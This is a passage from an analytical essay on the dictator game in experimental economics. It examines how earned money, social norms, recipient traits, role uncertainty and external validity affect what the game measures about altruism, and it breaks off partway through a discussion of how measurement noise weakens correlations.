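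In an experiment by Bradley Ruffle, recipients took a quiz that determined how much there was to divide. On average, dictators gave 45% to recipients who scored in the top half and 23% to those in the bottom half, compared with 34% when the amount was random. So a poor performance seems to have counted against the recipient.

### Does altruism disappear when people earn the money?

How dictators treat money that recipients earned is evidence against the idea that altruism is only a side effect of free money. Cherry and colleagues' results could suggest that idea, since they call it rational behaviour when a dictator with earned money gives nothing. But if earning the money simply made people selfish, it wouldn't matter who had earned it, and dictators would have kept what the recipients earned. In the Danish experiment, where both people had earned the money, dictators gave about as often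 as with a windfall.

However, respect for earned claims doesn't fully explain why so many dictators gave nothing. A rule that people may keep what they earn doesn't forbid them to share it. A dictator who wanted the recipient to have some money could still have given a dollar or two, as people do when they give part of their wages to charity, but almost nobody in these experiments did. This suggests that most of these students didn't care enough about an anonymous fellow student to give anything once they felt entitled to keep the money.

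The exam could also have hinted at what the researcher expected. Someone who has to earn $40 and is then asked whether she would like to give it away may think the researcher expects her to say no. This effect would be hard to separate from that of a norm, since in both cases the dictator is working out what is appropriate.

People also differ in how much they respect earned claims. Barr, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Economic status and acknowledgement of earned entitlement*, ran four-person dictator games in Britain and South Africa. Relatively well-off participants gave others amounts that reflected what each had started with, and did so more when the starting amounts were earned than when they were random. So when money is earned, two dictators who care equally about other people may give different amounts because they disagree about what someone deserves for their work.

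### Norms as an explanation

Guala and Mittone (2010), in *Paradigmatic experiments*, argue that the dictator game is very useful for studying social norms, but that economists have not made good use of it because they lack an adequate theory of norms. They also discuss the complaint that the game's results are too fragile to test theories with. If norms depend on the details of a situation, results that change with those details are evidence about norms, even though they make a fixed preference harder to measure.

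A norm inferred from dictators' own choices explains very little, as does a reference point chosen after the fact. Krupka and Weber largely avoid this problem because they collected ratings from people who did not play and used weights from one experiment to predict choices in others. But their method still requires new ratings for every new version of the game. The ratings show that people disapprove more of taking than of not giving, but they don't explain why.

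In *Applying Adam Smith's Theory of Moral Sentiments to elicited social norms*, Serdarevic and Tjøtta (2022) use Smith's 1759 book to try to explain norms about sharing. In Smith's theory, people learn what is proper by judging others and noticing how others judge them. In the dictator game, an onlooker imagines being the dictator and asks whether the motive suits the situation. She also imagines being the recipient and asks whether she would feel gratitude or resentment.

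Smith thought people judge too little kindness harshly and too much kindness mildly. This fits Krupka and Weber's ratings, in which keeping all $10 scored −0.80 and giving it all away scored 0.18. The theory is less helpful for a game that nobody has rated, because it doesn't predict how much resentment an onlooker would imagine when a dictator takes $2 rather than giving $3.

### Can someone follow a norm and still be an altruist?

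Krupka and Weber's utility function has no term for the recipient's welfare, which might suggest that norms leave no room for altruism. But their experiment could not have detected such a term if it were a constant value for each dollar. Let *b* be the value a dictator puts on each dollar of her own and *d* the value she puts on each dollar the recipient gets, *y*. The two amounts always add up to $10, so

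*bx* + *dy* + *γN* = 10*d* + (*b* − *d*)*x* + *γN*

The 10*d* term is the same whatever the dictator does, so her choices depend only on the difference between *b*, the value she places on each of her own dollars, and *d*, the value she places on each of the recipient's. Krupka and Weber estimated the weight on the dictator's own money at 0.656. That could mean that she values her own dollars at 0.656 and the recipient's at nothing, or her own at 1 and the recipient's at 0.344. Their results show that concern for final payoffs can't explain why people behave differently in the two games, but it could still affect how much they give in both.

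A dictator can also follow a sharing norm for altruistic reasons. Suppose one dictator splits the money because she would be ashamed not to, while another wants the recipient to do well and uses the norm to judge how much a decent person would give. On Nagel's definition of altruism, which allows for mixed motives, the second is an altruist even though she follows a norm, but the first is not if shame is her only reason. In Smith's account, the norm itself comes partly from people imagining how the recipient feels.

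To distinguish dictators who give out of shame from those who want the recipient to do well, a researcher would have to see what they do when the norm lets them keep the money. Those who give out of shame should stop, while the others should still give something. Experiments with earned money come close to this test, and nearly all the dictators in them gave nothing. But these dictators were students deciding whether to give to another student who had no obvious need of the money.

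## How does the recipient affect what is measured?

The recipient in a standard dictator game is an unusual person to give money to. The dictator doesn't know whether the recipient needs it and has only the experimenter's word that he exists. The recipient can't ask for anything and didn't choose to take part. Researchers have changed each of these features, and dictators often give quite different amounts as a result.

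### A recipient who needs the money

In 1996, Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman published a double-blind comparison of two recipients. Some dictators could give to an anonymous student, who received 10.6% of the money on average. Others could give to the American Red Cross, which received 31%.

In *Using social norms to explain giving behavior*, Eckel, Hoover and colleagues (2023) surveyed 710 people who had started at Rice University between 2016 and 2019. Each person divided $20 with an anonymous first-year student and, separately, with a UNICEF appeal for COVID-19 relief in India.

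| | First-year student | Charity |
|---|---|---|
| Average gift | $6.54 | $11.60 |
| Gave nothing | 29% | 21% |
| Gave everything | 6% | 26% |

The share of people who gave something rose by only eight percentage points, so most of the extra money came from larger gifts. Among those who gave, the average gift was about $9.20 to the student and about $14.70 to the charity.

Other studies have found similar differences. In a meta-analysis of laboratory experiments by Umer, Kurosaki and Iwasaki, cited by Eckel and colleagues, dictators gave 21% of the endowment to students and 45% to charities. In Konow's experiments with charities that help the needy, the most common gift was the entire endowment, and he found that familiarity with the charities could not explain this.

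But a charity differs from a student in more than need. Before they decided, the Rice participants read a long paragraph about deaths and oxygen shortages in India but read nothing comparable about the student. Some of the extra giving may be a response to that appeal.

People also apply different norms to the two recipients. The Rice participants rated each possible gift by Krupka and Weber's method, on the same scale from −1 to 1. Giving nothing scored about the same for the student (−0.48) and the charity (−0.55). Giving everything scored 0.35 for the student and 0.84 for the charity. Participants rated an equal split most appropriate for the student and the whole $20 most appropriate for the charity.

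When Eckel and colleagues used the average ratings to predict gifts, people seemed to care more about following the norm if the recipient was a charity than if it was a student. The difference was no longer significant when they used each person's own ratings. They suggest that people are about equally willing to follow the norm for both recipients but agree less about what the norm is for a student.

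In Engel's meta-analysis, dictators gave about 9 percentage points more of the endowment when the recipient was deserving. Grech and colleagues put the increase at about 13 points in their corrected version of his data. A recipient can need help without seeming to deserve it. In an experiment by Christina Fong, cited by Eckel and colleagues, gifts to poor recipients depended heavily on whether dictators blamed the poverty on bad luck or lack of effort.

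Dictators also gave more when there were several recipients, by about 15 points in Engel's estimate and 11 in the corrected one. This increase needn't reflect greater concern for others, because a dictator who shares equally gives away half of her money when there is one recipient and two thirds when there are two.

### Little altruism, or little reason to give?

If a dictator gives nothing to another student, she may not care about him, or she may see no reason why he should have the money instead of her. Suppose she thinks about what each of them has outside the laboratory as well as the $10, and puts half as much weight on his welfare as on her own:

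*U* = ln(*W* + 10 − *t*) + ½ ln(*R* + *t*)

Here *W* is her other wealth and *R* is his, and the logarithms again make each further dollar count for less.

Suppose a dictator has $10 to divide and counts the recipient's gain at half its value. If both have $1,000, a dollar does about as much good for either of them, so she gives nothing. If he has only $100, a dollar does him about ten times as much good as it does her. Even at half weight, his gain is about five times her loss, so she gives him all $10.

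A dictator who cares half as much about a stranger as about herself is remarkably altruistic. Yet in the standard game, where the recipient is about as well off as she is, she would give nothing, just like someone who cares only about herself. She would give only if she weighted the recipient's welfare at more than 99% of her own.

Many dictators in experiments do give to other students, so they can't be reasoning in this way unless they care about strangers almost as much as themselves. They may be looking only at the money in the game, where one person has $10 and the other has nothing, which makes a fellow student seem poor. Looking only at that money fits a rule for dividing a windfall better than it fits concern for how well off the two people are.

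Choosing a needy recipient gives altruists a clearer reason to give, but it also makes the amount given depend on participants' opinions about charities and about who deserves help. Someone who gives nothing to UNICEF may be selfish, or may think the money won't reach the people who need it.

### Seeing and hearing the recipient

When the recipient is anonymous, the dictator has no particular person to care about. Bohnet and Frey, in *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behavior in Dictator Games*, tested whether this affects giving among first-semester economics students at the University of Zurich. Each dictator had 13 Swiss francs (about $10 at the time) to divide with someone else in the classroom.

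In one version, neither person knew who the other was. In a second, recipients held up numbers so that dictators could see which person they were paired with. In a third, recipients also told the class their name, where they came from, what they planned to study and what their hobbies were. In a fourth, the pair stood up and looked at each other in silence for a few seconds. In every version, dictators put their gifts in envelopes in secret, so the experimenters could not tell who gave what.

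| What people knew | Dictators | Average gift | Gave nothing | Split equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither knew who the other was | 39 | 26% | 28% | 25% |
| Dictator saw recipient | 18 | 35% | 11% | 39% |
| Dictator saw and heard recipient | 25 | 52% | 0% | 16% |
| Both saw each other | 18 | 50% | 0% | 71% |

Seeing the recipient made no significant difference by itself (p = 0.15). The average gift doubled when the dictator also heard a few facts about the recipient, or when the dictator and recipient looked at each other.

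Bohnet and Frey designed the experiment to answer a 1996 argument by Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith that dictators give more when they feel closer to the recipient because they bring habits of reciprocity into the laboratory, even though nobody there can return the favour. Bohnet and Frey thought that closeness could also increase giving without reciprocity, by turning a stranger into a particular person. They reasoned that reciprocity should push gifts towards an equal split, the usual standard of fairness, while sympathy for a particular person should make gifts vary more.

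The average gift was almost the same in the last two versions, but a majority of dictators split equally only in the version where the recipient could also identify them. In that version, the recipient knew who had filled the envelope, and the two might meet again in lectures. Dictators therefore had the ordinary reasons for generosity that the game is meant to remove. These reasons were much weaker when only the dictator knew who the other person was, yet dictators still gave about half on average.

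The groups were small, and Engel's larger collection suggests a smaller effect. Using a corrected version of his data, Grech and colleagues estimate that identification raises giving by about 5 percentage points. That estimate combines many kinds of identification, some of which, such as a number held up in a classroom, may have little effect on giving.

Identifying recipients also makes dictators harder to compare. One dictator may be paired with someone she finds charming and another with someone who bores her, and some of the difference between their gifts would then come from the recipients. Keeping recipients anonymous removes this variation, along with much of what would normally make a person care about them.

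The students in Zurich talked about themselves but didn't ask for anything. In a 2011 experiment, James Andreoni and Justin Rao let recipients communicate with the dictator, including by asking for money. Dictators gave more whenever the recipient could speak, and gave least when only the dictator could. A request may make the dictator think about the other person, or it may just make her feel awkward about refusing. Either way, dictators probably give less in the standard game because the recipient can't speak.

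### Doubting that the recipient exists

Someone who gives out of concern for the recipient has to believe that the recipient will get the money. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Moore (2001), in *Some doubts about measuring self-interest using dictator experiments*, suspected that double-blind procedures weaken this belief. A dictator who never sees the recipient and puts her gift in an untraceable envelope may wonder whether she really has a partner and where the money will go. She may also start to treat the experiment as a game. If so, researchers who use these procedures will overestimate how selfish people are.

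Doubt about whether the recipient exists can cause a large error. Suppose that dictators who believe the recipient is real give 30% on average, and that a third of all dictators don't believe it and so give nothing. The overall average is then 20%. The doubters would also look less altruistic than the others, when they are only more suspicious.

The anonymous version in Zurich offers some indirect evidence that doubt about whether the recipients are real, rather than privacy, explains much of the selfishness in double-blind games. It hid the dictators' choices from the experimenters, but everyone sat in the same room and could check that the recipients were real. Only 28% of these dictators gave nothing, which is much closer to the 21% in the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues than to the 62% that Bohnet and Frey report for an earlier double-blind experiment. But the experiments also used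 different instructions, and Bohnet and Frey expected their students to be slightly more generous anyway because of how they had recruited them.

Some participants doubt that the recipient exists, and in some experiments there is no recipient. Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues (2022), in *Willingness to be the recipient during the dictator game*, told 50 Japanese students that a lottery had made them dictators and that each had a partner. In fact, all 50 were dictators and there were no recipients. The students gave an average of 258 yen out of 900, or 29%, so the deception probably convinced many of them.

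Experimental economists have long had a "de facto prohibition" on deceiving participants (Ortmann and Hertwig, 2002, *The Costs of Deception*). But a participant may not know whether a particular researcher follows it, and one who was misled in an earlier study has good reason to be suspicious.

### Deciding before the roles are drawn

In the standard game, half of the participants make no decision but still have to be paid, which is expensive for the researcher. Role uncertainty is a common way to save money, as Walkowitz (2017) notes in *On the Validity of Cost-Saving Methods in Dictator-Game Experiments*. Everyone decides as if they were the dictator, and a draw then determines whose decisions count.

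This shouldn't change what people give if they care only about the final payoffs. Suppose a participant has an equal chance of either role, and her partner would give her *r* dollars out of $10. If *u* gives the value she places on her own payoff and her partner's, in that order, her expected utility is

½ *u*(10 − *t*, *t*) + ½ *u*(*r*, 10 − *r*)

Her own decision, *t*, appears only in the first half, which is the same choice she would face as a dictator in the standard game. She should therefore give the same amount here as she would in that game.

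Herne and colleagues found that people gave more under role uncertainty, when they decided before a draw determined who would be the dictator. They gave an average of €7.61 out of €16, compared with €5.47 among participants who already knew they were dictators. The share who gave at least half was 70% under role uncertainty and 42% without it. Among participants who had not done the writing exercise about the recipient's feelings, the average was still €1.47 higher under role uncertainty.

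One explanation is that people who may end up as recipients are more likely to imagine being one. Another is that they feel less powerful. Herne and colleagues cite evidence that power makes people less inclined to take someone else's perspective. They also cite an experiment in which giving fell as the chance of being the dictator rose.

Role uncertainty may also make it cheaper to feel generous. A player's decision to give $4 costs her only $2 on average, because half the time it doesn't count. The recipient's expected gain is halved too, so concern for him gives her no reason to change her decision. But if she wants to think of herself as generous, she may get that satisfaction just from deciding to give, which now costs her half as much on average.

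Role uncertainty may also change who gives most. In the standard game, participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about sharing other people's feelings tended to give more. Role uncertainty mainly raised gifts from people with low scores, so this pattern disappeared. If these scores reflect something close to altruism, the standard game measured it better. However, this result came from exploratory analysis, and across all participants none of the empathy scores was significantly correlated with giving.

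Before assigning roles, Hashimoto and colleagues asked 50 participants which role they would prefer. The ten who said they would rather be the recipient later gave 416 yen on average, compared with 218 yen for the others.

Preferring to be the recipient is odd for either a selfish person or an altruist, since a dictator can choose any division and a recipient can choose nothing. People with this preference agreed more strongly that they would feel bad about getting the larger share, and the researchers suggest that they wanted to avoid responsibility for the decision. Of the 22 participants who split the money equally, nine preferred to be recipients. So some of the most generous dictators may have preferred someone else to decide, much like those who paid a dollar to leave the game in the experiment by Dana and colleagues.

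### When everyone gives and receives

In the interactive version, every participant gives to one person and receives from another, so the recipient has an endowment of his own instead of starting with nothing.

Suppose everyone starts with $10. A participant gives *t* and expects everyone else to give *r*. She then expects to end up with 10 − *t* + *r*, and expects the person she gives to to end up with 10 − *r* + *t*. These amounts are equal only if *t* = *r*, so someone who dislikes inequality should give whatever she expects others to give. If she expects them to keep everything, she should keep everything too, although she might have split the money equally in the standard game.

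The interactive version also changes how people respond to the price of giving. If the experimenter doubles every dollar given, someone who wants equal payoffs should give less in the standard game. In the interactive version, if everyone gave everything away, they would all end up with an equal payoff of $20. People who care about equality and people who care about the total then have the same reason to give.

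Grech and colleagues checked which version each experiment in Engel's collection had used. Their estimates imply that the interactive version, in which each dictator is also a recipient, lowers giving by about 5 percentage points when a dollar given is worth a dollar to the recipient, and raises it by about 3 points when it is worth two. Andreoni and Miller introduced this version in their experiment testing whether students' giving was consistent. Some of their students' apparent taste for efficiency may therefore have come from being recipients as well.

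The same meta-analysis found about 5 points less giving under role uncertainty, whereas Herne and colleagues found more. Only a few experiments in the meta-analysis used role uncertainty, so the direct comparison by Herne and colleagues is better evidence. But their study was small and took place at one Finnish university, so the effect may differ elsewhere.

Which group appears more generous can depend on the version of the game. Grech and colleagues report that in a representative American sample, women gave more than men in the interactive version but less in the standard one. They also point out that some well-known comparisons between men and women, or between an elite and everyone else, used the interactive version for at least one group.

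### A recipient who can stay out

In ordinary life, someone who needs help often has to ask for it. Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, tried to bring the dictator game closer to this. They thought the standard game is so unfamiliar that dictators rely on small cues, such as whether the rules allow taking. They expected dictators to show more stable preferences if the recipient had chosen to take part.

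The participants were 288 students in Brno, in the Czech Republic, and each dictator was paired with a recipient. The dictator started with €15 and the recipient with €5. In two of the four versions, the recipient first decided whether to enter the game. If he stayed out, both kept what they had. In the two baseline versions, a random device decided this for him. Dictators could give up to €8, and in one version of each kind they could also take up to €3. They chose what to do if the recipient entered, before they knew whether he had.

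| | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer | Made the most selfish choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random entry, could only give | 33 | 64% | €1.27 | 36% |
| Random entry, could also take | 38 | 42% | −€0.24 | 32% |
| Voluntary entry, could only give | 36 | 50% | €1.67 | 50% |
| Voluntary entry, could also take | 37 | 43% | −€0.32 | 43% |

The option to take lowered the share of givers by 22 percentage points with random entry, much as in the earlier taking experiments, although the evidence is borderline (p = 0.057). The share fell by only 7 points with voluntary entry, which is not significant (p = 0.366). Abraham and Krčál take this as preliminary evidence that dictators respond less to the option to take when the recipient has chosen to enter, and suggest that the new game may be better for comparing people's preferences.

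This conclusion depends on the two falls being different, which the experiment doesn't establish. The difference between them was 15 points with a standard error of 16, so the data are compatible with voluntary entry either removing the effect entirely or making it larger. The experiment would need roughly nine times as many dictators to detect a difference of this size reliably.

The average transfers don't support the conclusion either. The option to take lowered them by €1.51 with random entry and by €1.99 with voluntary entry. By this measure, dictators were at least as sensitive to the rules when recipients had chosen to take part.

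The share of givers was almost the same in the two games that allowed taking (42% and 43%). In the two games that didn't, 64% gave after random entry and 50% after voluntary entry. If that difference is real, voluntary entry made the fall in giving smaller by reducing how many people gave when taking wasn't allowed. Dictators didn't become more likely to give when the recipient had, in effect, asked for help.

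Abraham and Krčál also considered whether dictators might reward recipients for trusting them. If the dictator can take money, a recipient who chooses to enter the game risks losing €3, and the dictator might feel that she should not exploit this. But when taking was possible, dictators treated recipients who had chosen to enter about the same as those whom the random device had entered.

Dictators also reported what they thought recipients expected. With random entry, the option to take clearly lowered this amount, from €0.99 to −€0.69. With voluntary entry, it fell from €1.77 to €0.96, which could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Dictators apparently assumed that recipients who chose to enter were hoping for money, but when taking was possible, they gave these recipients no more on average than those who had no choice about entering.

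Choosing to enter also means something different in each game. If the dictator can only give, the recipient can't lose by entering, so entering is almost no evidence that he needs or wants the money more than anyone else. If the dictator can also take, the recipient gives up a safe €5 for a chance of more, and the dictator could see that choice as trust, need or greed. People who ask for help outside the laboratory usually give a reason, which the recipients in Brno could not do.

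## Does giving in the game predict generosity outside it?

Someone who gives $3 to a stranger in a laboratory may not be generous to neighbours, colleagues or charities. The dictator game's external validity, or whether its results hold outside the experiment, involves two questions: whether people are, on average, about as generous in the game as they are elsewhere, and whether people who give more in the game also give more elsewhere.

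The game can predict how generous people are on average without predicting who is more generous, and the reverse is also possible. If everyone gave three times as large a share of their money in the laboratory as outside it, the game would overstate average generosity threefold but still rank people correctly. The averages could also match even if different people were generous in each setting. A charity forecasting donations needs the average to be right, but the ranking matters to a psychologist who calls one person more altruistic than another.

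### Levitt and List's doubts and Camerer's reply

In 2007, the economists Steven Levitt and John List gave six reasons to doubt that games like this one show how people behave elsewhere. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, summarise them:

- Participants act under the experimenter's scrutiny.
- Their decisions are unlikely to remain anonymous.
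- The context matters, and experimenters cannot fully control it.
- The stakes differ from those in real life.
- People who take part in experiments differ from the people whose behaviour economists want to explain.
- The rules limit what participants can do and for how long.

Most of these features mainly distort the average gift. They distort the ranking of people by generosity only when they affect people differently. *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies* (Bartoš and Levely, 2023) describes an example from Sierra Leone, where dictators gave more when a white foreigner was present. But people with a lot of experience of aid organisations gave less when a foreigner was present, because they thought the results might affect what aid they got in future.

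Colin Camerer replied in 2011 with a paper whose title referred to "success" in generalising from the laboratory to the field. He also questioned how much generalising matters, writing that most experimental economists agree that "realism, generalizability, or external validity are not especially important". Bartoš and Levely similarly defend the games as valuable because they are abstract and leave out the reputation and social pressure that influence an ordinary donation.

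Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez doubt that many experimental economists would be happy to study only how people play games. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) supports their view. It examined 52 papers from leading economics journals that used social preference games without any field data. In 34 of them, the researchers mentioned settings outside the laboratory where they expected similar behaviour.

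I think Camerer's defence works for some uses of the dictator game but not for measuring altruism. An experiment can show that fear of rejection isn't the only reason for generous ultimatum offers, even if nothing in ordinary life resembles a dictator game. But altruism is supposed to persist outside the laboratory, so a measure of it should help predict how people behave there.

### Is there an average to match?

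Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez observed the same people in the game and outside it. In their experiment at the London School of Economics, 63% of dictators gave something and 25% gave exactly half of their £10. On another day, the researchers paid participants £30 for their time, and an assistant outside the laboratory then asked each of them for a donation or a favour.

Of those asked to donate, 58% gave to a children's charity, 50% to the laboratory's research fund and 33% to an environmental charity. Nobody gave more than £5, a sixth of the £30 they had just received. About as many people gave to the children's charity as gave in the game, but they gave a much smaller share of their money. Favours were more common than donations, with 70% lending the assistant their phone and 88% helping him carry boxes to the basement.

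These figures differ so much that it is hard to say what average the game should match. Results also vary widely in experiments on people who didn't know they were being studied. Nobody shared casino chips at a bus stop, but half of the households forwarded a stranger's money.

A researcher may only need to know whether something that increases giving in the laboratory also increases it elsewhere. In *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, Coppock and Green (2014) compared social science experiments run in both settings. The effects corresponded closely, with a rank correlation of 0.73, but Coppock and Green warn that the ad hoc way researchers choose such comparisons may distort this figure. Their review also isn't specific to dictator games.

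Bartoš and Levely describe two relevant experiments. In India, Gautam Rao found that after poor students joined their schools, rich students gave more in a dictator game and, according to school records, volunteered more for charity. In Iraq, Salma Mousa put Christians and Muslims in the same football teams. This made them more willing to play together but had no effect on how they divided a donation between religious charities, a choice much like a dictator game. If Mousa had measured only the donation, she would have missed a real change in behaviour.

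### Following the same people out of the laboratory

To find out whether the game ranks people correctly, researchers have to observe the same people both in the game and outside it. Matthias Benz and Stephan Meier did this at the University of Zurich, where students could donate to two funds, one for students in financial difficulty and one for foreign students. In their 2008 study, 99 students played a dictator game whose recipient was a social fund, and 83 played one whose recipient was a charity. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez describe the correlation between giving in the charity version and real donations as weak.

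Axel Franzen and Sonja Pointner (2013) used misdirected letters, much as Stoop did, but sent them to students who had already played the dictator game. The students were in two groups, of 27 and 75, at the universities of Cologne and Bern. Those who had given more in the game were somewhat more likely to return the letter, but Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez again class the relationship as weak. The margin of error on a correlation is more than 0.2 in either direction with 75 people and almost 0.4 with 27, so the study could not measure a weak relationship precisely.

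Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez list 27 earlier studies that compared people's behaviour in economic games with something they did or reported outside the games. Only six used the dictator game, and all six had mixed results. One, a study of 487 Ugandan teachers, found a weak link between how much they gave in the game and how much of their contracted time they had spent teaching in the previous month.

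Researchers describe this evidence quite differently. Bartoš and Levely cite the Ugandan study as one of seven that support the game's external validity. Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Gender differences in dictator giving*, call the game an effective measure of altruism and note that giving in it correlates positively with returning money, donating to charity and helping with a task. These descriptions are compatible, because a correlation can be positive and still too weak to tell us much about any one person.

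### Boxes, phones and charity buckets

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez worried that most earlier studies compared one game with one kind of behaviour. If researchers try many such pairs and publish the ones that correlate, readers will get too favourable an impression. They therefore used several games and several situations, with 363 participants who were mostly current and former students. Each person came to the laboratory on three days of the same week:

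1. On the first day, participants filled in a questionnaire about how often they had done 20 kind things, such as giving money to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings.
2. On the second day, they played dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games, and one game drawn at random determined their extra pay.
3. On the third day, they did an unrelated task, collected their £30 and met the assistant on the way out.

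The £30 always included ten coins, so nobody could refuse to donate for lack of change. Each participant faced only one of the five situations. The table shows how their behaviour correlated with what they had given as dictators.

| Request | People | Agreed | Correlation with dictator transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry boxes | 50 | 88% | 0.04 |
| Lend a phone | 44 | 70% | 0.06 |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% | −0.25 |
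| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% | 0.20 |
| Give to the laboratory | 48 | 50% | −0.05 |

None of the correlations between giving in the dictator game and behaviour outside it was significant at the usual 5% level. The largest was negative, meaning that dictators who had given more in the game tended to give less to the children's charity. The other games were no better at predicting behaviour. Of 48 correlations between games and behaviour outside them, only one was significant, and chance alone would produce about two.

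Each group was small, and nearly everyone carried the boxes, so there was little variation for the game to predict. The five results are more informative when combined. Weighted by group size, they average about 0.01, with a margin of error of roughly 0.12. A strong relationship between dictator giving and this kind of everyday help is therefore very unlikely, at least among these students.

The published version, *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019), adds a meta-analysis of earlier studies. According to *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?* (Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2020), the average correlation between games and field behaviour was 0.14, or 0.27 in papers with significant results. These figures cover all the games, not just the dictator game.

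With a correlation of 0.14, giving in the game predicts generosity outside it only slightly better than guessing. Suppose we split people into a more generous and a less generous half, once by their behavior in the game and once by their behavior outside it. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 54% of the more generous half in the game would also be in the more generous half outside it, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.

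### What should the game predict?

A low average may partly reflect poor choices of what to compare. Researchers have related economic games to catching shrimps, drinking beer and registering books in a library. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla point out that without an agreed list of behaviours a game should predict, researchers can dismiss a failure by saying the game was never meant to predict that behaviour. They can just as easily find an analogy to explain a success.

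They tried to draw up such a list from what specialists expect. They used a language model to examine a further 433 papers. Among the dictator-game papers that mentioned any outside setting, 61% mentioned political and social issues and only 22% mentioned charity. But when they surveyed 89 people on a mailing list for experimental economists, respondents ranked charity among the five settings most closely related to such games, and political and social issues eighth. So even specialists don't have a settled view, although charity is an obvious place to look for altruism.

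### When the recipient is a charity

The version of the game closest to real donating is one in which the dictator can give to a charity. Cartwright and Thompson (2022) report in *Using Dictator Game Experiments to Learn About Charitable Giving* that well over fifty studies have used this version. They recommend it to policy makers as a simple way to test methods of encouraging donations. This use requires only that the methods have similar effects in the game and outside it.

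There is less evidence that the game ranks people correctly by generosity. In Zurich, Benz and Meier found only a weak correlation between giving in the game and giving outside it, even though both involved giving money to a good cause. Jeffrey Carpenter and Caitlin Myers used both a standard and a charity version of the game in Vermont, with 205 volunteer firefighters and 189 other residents. According to Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's summary, giving was related to being a volunteer and to the hours of training volunteers reported, but not to the hours they reported spending on calls or to records of how often they responded. The records are the best of these measures because they don't depend on what volunteers say about themselves.

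A stronger correlation in the charity version would also be harder to interpret. Someone who likes a particular cause will give to it in the laboratory and at home, so the game could predict her donations well without showing how much she cares about other people in general.

### Comparing gifts with what people say about themselves

A questionnaire covers many occasions, so it might reveal a relationship that a single request for help does not. In the London experiment, dictator transfers correlated at 0.20 with the 20-item questionnaire about past kindness. This was statistically significant, unlike any of the correlations with what the same people did outside the laboratory. But the correlation with the three items about money, which a game about money should predict best, was only 0.04.

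Binder, Schultze and colleagues found a somewhat stronger relationship in *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* (2026). They pooled 22 data sets with 5,806 people who had answered questions about helping, punishing people who take advantage of a group, and standing up to authority. In six of these data sets, 1,843 people also played economic games. Dictator transfers correlated at 0.27 with self-reported helping, but had no comparable positive relationship with the other two scales. We would expect this if the game measures something specific to helping.

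Binder and colleagues also report that the odds of giving anything were almost five times as high for people who scored one unit higher on helping. But the model predicted giving poorly, explaining only about 9% of the variation in whether people gave and 3% of the variation in how much givers gave.

A more serious problem is that none of the recipients was real. By Binder and colleagues' count, 1,594 of the players knew this and were asked to act as if the recipients existed, while the other 249 were deceived into thinking they did. A dictator who knows there is no recipient is only describing how she would treat someone, much as she would on a questionnaire. The correlation between giving and self-reported helping did not differ significantly between the two groups, but the deceived group was too small for a precise test.

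Other questionnaires give similar figures. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined 770 studies of personality and behaviour in six economic games, including the dictator game. The average correlations for different traits ranged from −0.18 to 0.26.

Self-reports tend to agree more with each other than with behaviour in games. In *The Structure of Human Prosociality*, Böckler, Tusche and Singer (2016) gave 329 people 14 measures of helpful and generous behaviour and found that the self-reports grouped together, separately from the other measures. The weak agreement between self-reports and games could be the fault of the questionnaires as easily as of the games, since people can describe themselves as generous without giving anything up.

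### Other games and the opinion of friends

Giving in the dictator game predicts behaviour in other games much better than it predicts behaviour outside them. In the London study, dictator giving had a correlation of 0.48 with ultimatum offers, 0.36 with contributions to a public good and 0.26 with the amount sent in the trust game. In a larger study of 576 people, Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand found that people who gave more as dictators also tended to cooperate more in trust and public goods games. They called this tendency the "cooperative phenotype".

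McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018), in *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?*, point out that besides cooperation, the games all involve windfall money and an anonymous partner whom the player will probably never meet again. Someone might have a consistent way of dealing with this odd situation that has little to do with how she treats people she knows. In the study by Peysakhovich and colleagues, people who cooperated more in the games also endorsed cooperative values more strongly, but they did not report having cooperated more in the past.

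To test whether the games reflect a broader trait, McAuliffe and colleagues recruited 276 people in Miami, mostly students. Each made six decisions as a dictator, six as a sender in the trust game and six as a receiver. The researchers fitted a bifactor model, which separates what all the games share from what is specific to particular games and from random variation. They compared the shared part with participants' descriptions of their own altruism, trust and trustworthiness, and with descriptions by people who knew them well.

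Friends' descriptions of participants are a valuable check on the participants' own answers. Participants who want to look good might both give more in the game and exaggerate their kindness on a questionnaire, which would produce a correlation even if they are no kinder than anyone else. Their friends have no such reason to make their answers match what the participants did in the laboratory.

The common part, a statistical combination of 18 decisions in two kinds of game, had significant, moderate correlations with both self-reports and friends' reports. This is some of the best evidence that the games measure something people also show in ordinary life. But we can't assume that a single dictator transfer would correlate as strongly with those reports.

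Two hundred of the participants played again at least a week later, and this time the common part did not significantly predict either kind of report. The average dictator transfer was also lower, at 29% compared with 36% in the first session. McAuliffe and colleagues suggest that experience with the games changes what they measure. If so, the game works best on people who have never played it, which is a problem for laboratories that repeatedly invite the same students.

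### How stable is a person's transfer?

A measure of a lasting trait should give similar results when the same person takes it twice. Binder and colleagues cite correlations between first and second results for economic games in general of 0.57 to 0.63 over six weeks and 0.36 over about four months. They consider both estimates too low for assessing individuals.

Dictators are much more consistent within a single session. The average of the six transfers in the Miami experiment had a reliability of 0.91, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 between any two transfers. But someone who gave half a few minutes ago may simply do the same again, so this consistency doesn't show that she would make the same choice in a different month.

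### What noise does to a correlation

Unstable measures make correlations look weaker than they really are. Define the reliability of a measure as the share of the variation between people that reflects lasting differences between them, with the rest being noise. If the noise in the two measures is unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

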